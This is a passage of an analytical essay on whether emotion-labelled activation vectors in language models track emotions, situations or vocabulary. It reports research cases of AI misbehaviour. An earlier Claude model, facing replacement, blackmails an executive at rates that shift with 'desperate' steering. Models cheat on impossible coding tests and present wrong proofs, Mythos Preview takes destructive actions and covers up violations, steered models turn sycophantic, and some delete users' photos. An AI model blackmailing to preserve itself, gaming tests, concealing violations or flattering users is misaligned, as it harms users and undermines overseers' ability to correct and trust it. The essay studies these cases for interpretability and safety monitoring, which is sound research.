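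The two sides disagree more about words such as "want" and "pretend". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't show what the actor wants. The reply is that the gangster's aims still predict what happens on stage, and that users mostly deal with one character, the assistant, whose goals would matter for safety even if the underlying network had none. This is a good reason to keep the word "goal", but the label should specify whose goal it is. A readout named "the assistant's goal" should stay the same when the assistant meets new obstacles, and change when the model plays a character who wants something else.

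## When an internal variable counts as an emotion-like state

Researchers have something to check belief and goal readouts against, because a belief can be false and a goal can go unmet. Emotions are harder to check. Someone terrified of a harmless spider may know that it is harmless, so their fear is out of proportion but not false.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* applies Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief to emotions and finds no direct counterpart to accuracy. The closest is appropriateness, or whether an emotion fits the situation, which depends on how someone ought to respond. When two people witness the same act, one may feel guilt and the other shame, and each response may suit that person's values.

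The other criteria transfer only partly. The rules of probability define coherence for beliefs, but emotions don't imply one another, so no such rules determine how much fear should go with a given level of joy. An emotion readout should stay the same when someone rewords the text, though researchers haven't tested this as systematically for emotions as for truth. The evidence for uniformity so far shows that emotion readouts work across speakers and stories, but not that they work across subject areas. The use criterion has the best support, because steering a model along emotion directions changes its behaviour. But an emotion is supposed to change attention, memory and readiness to act together, which is much more than affecting the output.

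Under the weaker readings of an emotion label, a readout can be accurate or inaccurate. If "fear" means only that the model tracks a character's fear, the readout can be checked against whether the character is afraid in the story. Under the stronger reading, researchers could judge whether the state is appropriate by using people's ratings, collected in advance, of how threatening each situation is. They should report who the raters were.

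### Stories that never name the emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues built their vectors for 171 emotion words from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. A vector built from stories full of the word "afraid" might detect only that word, so they told the model to convey each emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and setting, and never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. In one "desperate" story, a man who has lost his job and his wife approaches a woman again despite being warned that he will be arrested.

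The vectors also responded to other texts. In a large collection of documents, each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. The team then wrote 12 messages that suggested an emotion without naming it, such as one from a parent whose daughter had just taken her first steps, and the matching vectors generally gave high readouts.

Banning a word doesn't remove the vocabulary that goes with it. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used static word vectors to test how much that vocabulary could explain. These vectors give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, based on the words it tends to appear near. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all the words in a story, ignoring their order, and calculated emotion directions much as Sofroniew and colleagues had.

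Anthropic hasn't released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written from the same prompt. On new topics, the averaged word vectors distinguished each emotion from the rest with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. They identified the right emotion out of 12 for 41–51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Directions built from the emotion words alone identified the right one for 28–33% of the stories.

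Excluding emotion words also made little difference in text that people had written. On a set of online comments labelled with 27 emotions, the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.82, and it fell by only about 0.01 after Barenholtz removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym.

Nobody has compared the two methods on the same stories, so Claude's own vectors may do much better than this. But success on stories without emotion words is weak evidence that a vector represents more than the words that usually accompany an emotion. Researchers need test cases in which the emotion changes but the vocabulary stays the same.

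### Changing only the dose

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts that differed only in a single number. In one set, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and the dose varies from safe to life-threatening. The team measured the model's emotion vectors just before its reply. As the dose rose, the "afraid" readout rose and the "calm" readout fell.

Another version separates danger from the user's mood. The user feels great, says all their pain is gone and asks for more Tylenol. In early layers, the "terrified" readout showed no clear difference between doses of 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg. In later layers, it was higher for the larger dose, and the gap was widest just before the reply. Counting words could not explain this gap because the two cheerful messages are almost identical, so the model must have combined the number with its context.

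The result supports the name "fear" over "frightening vocabulary", but not over "danger", because the dose changes how dangerous the situation is and nobody in the conversation is afraid. By the reasoning LeDoux applied to the brain's "fear system", "danger" would be the safer label. A test that varied danger and fear separately would compare this cheerful user with a terrified one who has taken a harmless dose. It would also need harmless situations in which the assistant's character had some reason to be afraid.

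### Preferences and the size of the push

To test whether the vectors affect choices, the team asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, which gave 4,032 comparisons. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players, for each activity. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

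The team also measured each emotion vector while the model read the name of an activity. Across activities, the "blissful" readout correlated with the Elo score at 0.71 and the "hostile" readout at −0.74. The team then steered half the activities with one vector at a time and left the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the original correlation between readout and preference. Vectors with higher readouts on preferred activities therefore also tended to raise the model's preference for an activity when the team added them.

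Much of this pattern may come from valence. A language model's ratings of how pleasant each emotion was had a correlation of 0.76 with how well that emotion's readout tracked preference, so valence would account for about 58% (0.76²) of the variation in that tracking across emotions. The experiment supports labels like "positive" and "negative" better than finer distinctions, such as "blissful" versus "happy".

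The steering was also very strong. The team added a "blissful" vector half as long as the average activation. "Blissful" readouts for the 64 activities ranged from −0.019 to 0.038. If these are fractions of the activation's length, as in the paper's other comparisons, the added vector was almost nine times as large as the entire natural range. At this strength, the model could misread an activity. When asked to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Some of the change in preference may therefore come from misreading the options, a risk the team acknowledges for strong steering.

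### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

The team used much smaller doses to test misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a company. Alex learns from its emails that the company will wipe and replace it in seven minutes, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an earlier, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version rarely blackmails anyone.

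| Steering, as a share of the activation's length | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate", 0.05 | 72% |
| Away from "desperate", 0.05 | 0% |
| Towards "calm", 0.05 | 0% |
| Away from "calm", 0.05 | 66% |

Steering with the same two vectors also changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Across seven tasks, the cheating rate was about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" and about 70% with strong steering towards it. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65% with strong steering away to about 10% with strong steering towards it.

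The main text describes no comparison with random directions, but other results partly make up for this by making general disturbance an unlikely explanation. The effects reversed with the sign of the vector, and different emotions had different effects. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, so valence alone can't explain the results. Weak steering towards "angry" raised the rate, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Vectors built from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion had modest or insignificant effects on blackmail.

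It is much less clear whether the unsteered model relies on "desperate". Unlike removing a vector, steering away from it subtracts a fixed amount, which can push the readout below any value it normally takes. The two can have different effects, as in the maze task, where steering with the "valence" direction changed behaviour but removing it barely did. The researchers could test whether the unsteered model relies on "desperate" by setting that readout to its average throughout the scenario. If it does, the blackmail rate should fall well below 22%, but stay near 22% when they do the same to random directions.

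The team also found higher "desperate" readouts on prompts that led to more blackmail. They had 50 responses to each of six prompts, but the readout before the response is the same for all 50, so the comparison has only six data points. That is too few to rule out a simpler predictor, such as how often a prompt mentions the deadline.

Steering also affected milder behaviour. Steering towards the "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors made the model agree with users too readily, and steering away from them made it harsh. When a user claimed to predict the future through painting, the model normally responded with polite scepticism. With the "loving" vector added, it told the user that their art connected past, present and future.

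### Emotions or situations

A vector built from stories about desperate people could detect situations that human writers would describe as desperate, rather than the emotion itself. For example, a model that is about to be wiped has few options and little time. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) develops this possibility into a rival explanation of the emotion vectors.

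On Peiris's account, the model represents features of its situation, such as how constrained it is, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. It then continues in a way that suits the situation. Emotion vectors work because they overlap with these features, but they miss anything that doesn't match one of the 171 emotion words.

Peiris draws much of the evidence from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from general release. The *System Card* covers three kinds of misbehaviour but doesn't report the same measurements for each.

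| Episode | Emotion vectors | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions while working on a task | Reported | Reported |
| Cheating after repeated failure | Reported | Not reported |
| Covering up a violation | Not reported | Reported |

In the destructive episodes, positive emotion vectors made harmful actions more likely, and negative ones made the model pause and reason. A vector for the personality trait "perfectionist" had the same effect as one for "paranoid". Peiris argues both put the model into a careful, risk-aware context. In the cheating episodes, a negative emotion, desperation, rose before the misbehaviour. Peiris thinks one mechanism, responding to the situation, explains both patterns better than a separate account for each emotion.

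When the model was given an impossible proof, the "desperate" readout rose while it attempted a real proof, fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and rose briefly when it questioned whether the trick would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readouts then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds satisfaction with a wrong proof hard to explain as an emotion. But people are often satisfied with work they wrongly believe is good, so this episode fits either account.

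When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector, the model cheated more but sometimes reasoned in calm, methodical prose. This result is similarly ambiguous. Peiris argues that a real cause of desperate behaviour should also make the text look desperate, but this is not a strong objection, because people can do desperate things calmly. The calm prose is better evidence against a different explanation, that the vector merely makes desperate-sounding words more likely.

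Peiris's most convincing argument is that the researchers chose 171 emotion words in advance, so they were bound to describe whatever they found in terms of emotions. Stories about 171 kinds of situation would probably also have yielded vectors that predict and change behaviour.

Peiris proposes measuring both feature activations and emotion readouts on the same episodes. In the cover-ups, features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active. If the emotion readouts stayed flat then, the emotion vectors would be failing to detect something important. In the cheating episodes, researchers could check whether features for cheating become active before the "desperate" readout rises. Anthropic has already used the two methods together on the model's answers about its own circumstances, and Peiris suggests that some of the missing results may already exist.

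If emotion vector readouts stayed flat during a cover-up, that would be a problem for anyone using the vectors as a safety monitor. It wouldn't refute the claim that desperation contributes to blackmail or cheating, since Sofroniew and colleagues say that emotions are only one cause among many. The timing test has a similar weakness, because on most theories of emotion a person has to register a situation before reacting to it. Features of the situation should therefore come first on either account.

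Interventions could distinguish the two accounts more clearly. The researcher would first identify features that represent the situation, such as "no options left", and remove their directions from the "desperate" vector.

| Intervention | If the emotion drives cheating | If the situation drives cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Steer with what remains of "desperate", on a task with honest solutions | Cheating rises | Cheating hardly changes |
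| Make the task impossible, but hold what remains of "desperate" at its average | Cheating rises less than usual | Cheating rises as usual |

The result might also be mixed. If the subtraction removed the "desperate" vector's entire effect, researchers would have no reason to prefer the emotional name to a plain description of the situation.

### The pain axis

Pain raises the same problem, because sentences about pain also describe distressing situations. Barenholtz reports on a study by Tagliabue and colleagues (2026), who looked for a "pain axis" in 25 models from five families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their main test set has 200 first-person sentences ending with "I feel:". Half describe physical pain, such as a knife slicing into a finger, or psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half are controls that describe fear, negative emotion, bad news about the world,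 neutral events or bodily sensations that don't hurt.

The direction is the difference in means between pain and control sentences, after the researchers removed the main directions of variation among the controls. On new sentences, it separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00, depending on the model. When the researchers steered models along it, the models wrote about their own worthlessness and failure, and some chose actions that deleted a user's photos or the model's own weights.

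An independent review had found that keyword counts reached an AUROC of only 0.73, and concluded that vocabulary couldn't explain the result. Barenholtz's averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, about halfway between the keyword counts and the language models. But all 25 language models separated intensely positive experiences from pain, while the word vectors did so only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71.

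It is harder to tell whether the direction tracks pain specifically or distress in general. Tagliabue and colleagues first argued that it tracks pain, because it had a low cosine with the directions for fear (0.12) and negative emotion (0.21). A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In a second version of the study, they showed that these low values depended on how they had built the direction.

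Subtracting the average of control categories can remove some of the distress that pain and fear share. Suppose an activation has two entries, one for distress and one for pain alone. Pain sentences average (2, 1), fear sentences (2, 0) and neutral ones (0, 0). Relative to neutral, the directions for pain and fear are (2, 1) and (2, 0), with a cosine of 0.89. If the researcher instead subtracts the average of five control categories, three as distressing as fear and two neutral, that average is (1.2, 0). The pain direction becomes (0.8, 1), and its cosine with the fear direction falls to 0.62.

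When Tagliabue and colleagues used neutral sentences as the shared baseline, the cosine with fear rose to 0.58 and with negative emotion to 0.77. Barenholtz found the same pattern in the averaged word vectors. So a low cosine with fear is poor evidence for the name "pain" unless the researcher reports which sentences served as the baseline.

Descriptions of painless injuries give better evidence. The models' readouts for these sentences were between −0.4 and 0.3, on a scale where pain sentences average about 0.7 and controls about −0.7. The direction therefore responds to more than injury, although the averaged word vectors also gave these sentences low readouts.

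"Distress" is probably a better name than "pain" for now. The direction overlaps with sadness (cosine 0.38) and promotes words such as "hurt", "shame" and "worthless". Shame and worthlessness are less surprising in a direction built partly from social and moral pain than in one that represents only physical pain. To test the narrower name, researchers could build a direction from physical pain alone and check whether it also responds to shame without injury.

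### Does the emotion reorganise anything?

Even if researchers showed that a vector tracks fear and not danger or distress, Goldenberg and Gross would still say the researchers had found a concept rather than an emotion. In their view, an emotion involves interpreting a situation and reorganising how a person processes everything else. They think Claude partly does the first, since its readouts depend on context.

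Critics also suspect that the vectors are too consistent to be emotions. A meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no reliable match between particular emotions and particular brain regions, and later work suggests that the same emotion varies between people and occasions. To these critics, a single vector for fear looks more like the learned meaning of a word than an emotion.

Some of that consistency comes from the method, because averaging 1,200 stories gives one vector per emotion however much the stories vary. Sofroniew and colleagues measured consistency better by building a second set of vectors from dialogues, based on the speaker's emotion, and comparing the two sets on the same texts. On average, the readouts from one set explained 66% of the variance in the other, but they explained much less for "calm" and "loving". By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this is reasonable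 convergent validity for most emotions and reason for caution about those two.

The more serious demand is that an emotion reorganise the system's processing while it lasts. Goldenberg and Gross argue that each pass through a language model has a fixed structure, so nothing in it narrows, speeds up or shifts for the length of an episode. In their view, a vector changes the output as any other feature of the context would. They would accept evidence of lasting changes in attention, speed and responses. They don't require a body, since a crowd under threat can show collective fear that no single body contains.

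For fear, their demand could become the following predictions. To test each one, the researcher would first raise the "afraid" readout, either with a frightening text or by steering at a natural dose.

| Prediction | Possible measurement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention narrows to the threat | Share of the model's attention that goes to threat-related tokens in a long document | The share is the same as in a calm condition |
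| Decisions about threats speed up | Length of the written reasoning before a decision | The reasoning is as long or longer |
| Memory favours threatening details | Accuracy on later questions about threatening and neutral details | Both kinds of accuracy change equally |
| Motivation shifts towards avoidance | Choices in a later task that doesn't mention fear | The choices don't change |
| The episode lasts and then fades | All these measurements over several turns after the danger has passed | The changes end at the next neutral sentence, or never fade |

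The researcher should repeat the tests with a direction unrelated to emotion, such as one for cooking, whose side effects on neutral text match those of the fear direction. This comparison is needed because a direction for any topic draws attention to words about that topic. A fear direction should also change memory and choices, and all three changes should occur together in the way the table describes.

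Defenders of the emotion vectors can reasonably reply that a model with a fixed structure can still change how it processes information. Its weights stay fixed during a conversation, but how much attention each token gets depends on the activations, so attention could narrow without any change to the architecture. A model that reasons in writing can also vary how long it deliberates, which is a kind of speed.

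In the Mythos Preview experiments that Peiris describes, steering with negative emotions increased deliberation. This doesn't support the simplest comparison with people, since fear is supposed to speed up their decisions about threats. Steering with "perfectionist" had a similar effect, so the increase is not specific to emotions. Fear might still behave differently from negative emotions as a group, so a direct test should use fear alone.

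The evidence on duration is also mixed. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model two versions of a message about an anniversary party, identical except that the user's marriage had lately been either "really good" or "really hard". In late layers, the "happy" readout stayed higher in the good version until the reply began, so the emotional context lasted beyond the words that set it.

The team then looked for a readout of a character's emotion that stays active whatever the character is talking about. They trained a probe on dialogues in which speakers expressed an emotion, hid it or discussed something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that scored highest had little recognisable emotional content. The team concluded that the probe had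 probably learned quirks of its training data, and they report no evidence of a persistent emotional state.

Some researchers suggest that a model may not need a persistent emotional state. A person has to carry sadness from one moment to the next, while a language model can use attention to look up an earlier sad event whenever it becomes relevant. This is a plausible reply to the objection that emotions must persist, but it makes the claim that a model has an emotion-like state harder to refute. People who make that claim should say in advance when the model will look up the event and which later choices this will affect.

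### Which reading the evidence supports

The weakest reading of "fear", that the model encodes the concept, has good support. The vectors respond to the expected passages in ordinary documents, and the dose tests show that they depend on more than vocabulary. The choice of a specific word is less certain, because closely related emotions have similar vectors and the "fear" vector might encode danger instead.

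There is also good evidence that the model tracks a particular character's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 prompts in which two people feel different emotions. When a later sentence referred back to one of them, even with a pronoun such as "her", the representation of that person's emotion became active again in later layers, while activity for the other person's emotion stayed low. This test is nearly the same as the one with the panicking sailor and the calm captain.

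The model seems to represent these emotions separately for the current speaker and the other speaker. In dialogues, the vectors for the current speaker's emotion were almost perpendicular to those for the other speaker's. The same was true when the dialogue was between "Person 1" and "Person 2" instead of the human and the assistant. A high "afraid" readout during the assistant's turn therefore reflects a representation of the current speaker as afraid, but the vector does not identify that speaker as the model itself.

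On the strongest reading, the model, or at least the assistant it plays, is in a state that works like fear. Readouts taken just before a reply predict its emotional content with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readouts taken at the end of the user's message. Steering the model towards "desperate" also leads it to cheat while sounding calm, which is hard to explain if the readouts reflect only the tone the model is preparing for its answer.

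The "desperate" vector comes closest to meeting the modest standard that Sofroniew and colleagues set for functional emotions. Small doses of it change serious decisions in the direction that the name predicts. The evidence still lacks a removal test and a comparison with the situation that usually produces desperation. None of the vectors has met Goldenberg and Gross's standard, and the evidence on fear itself supports nothing beyond the second reading.
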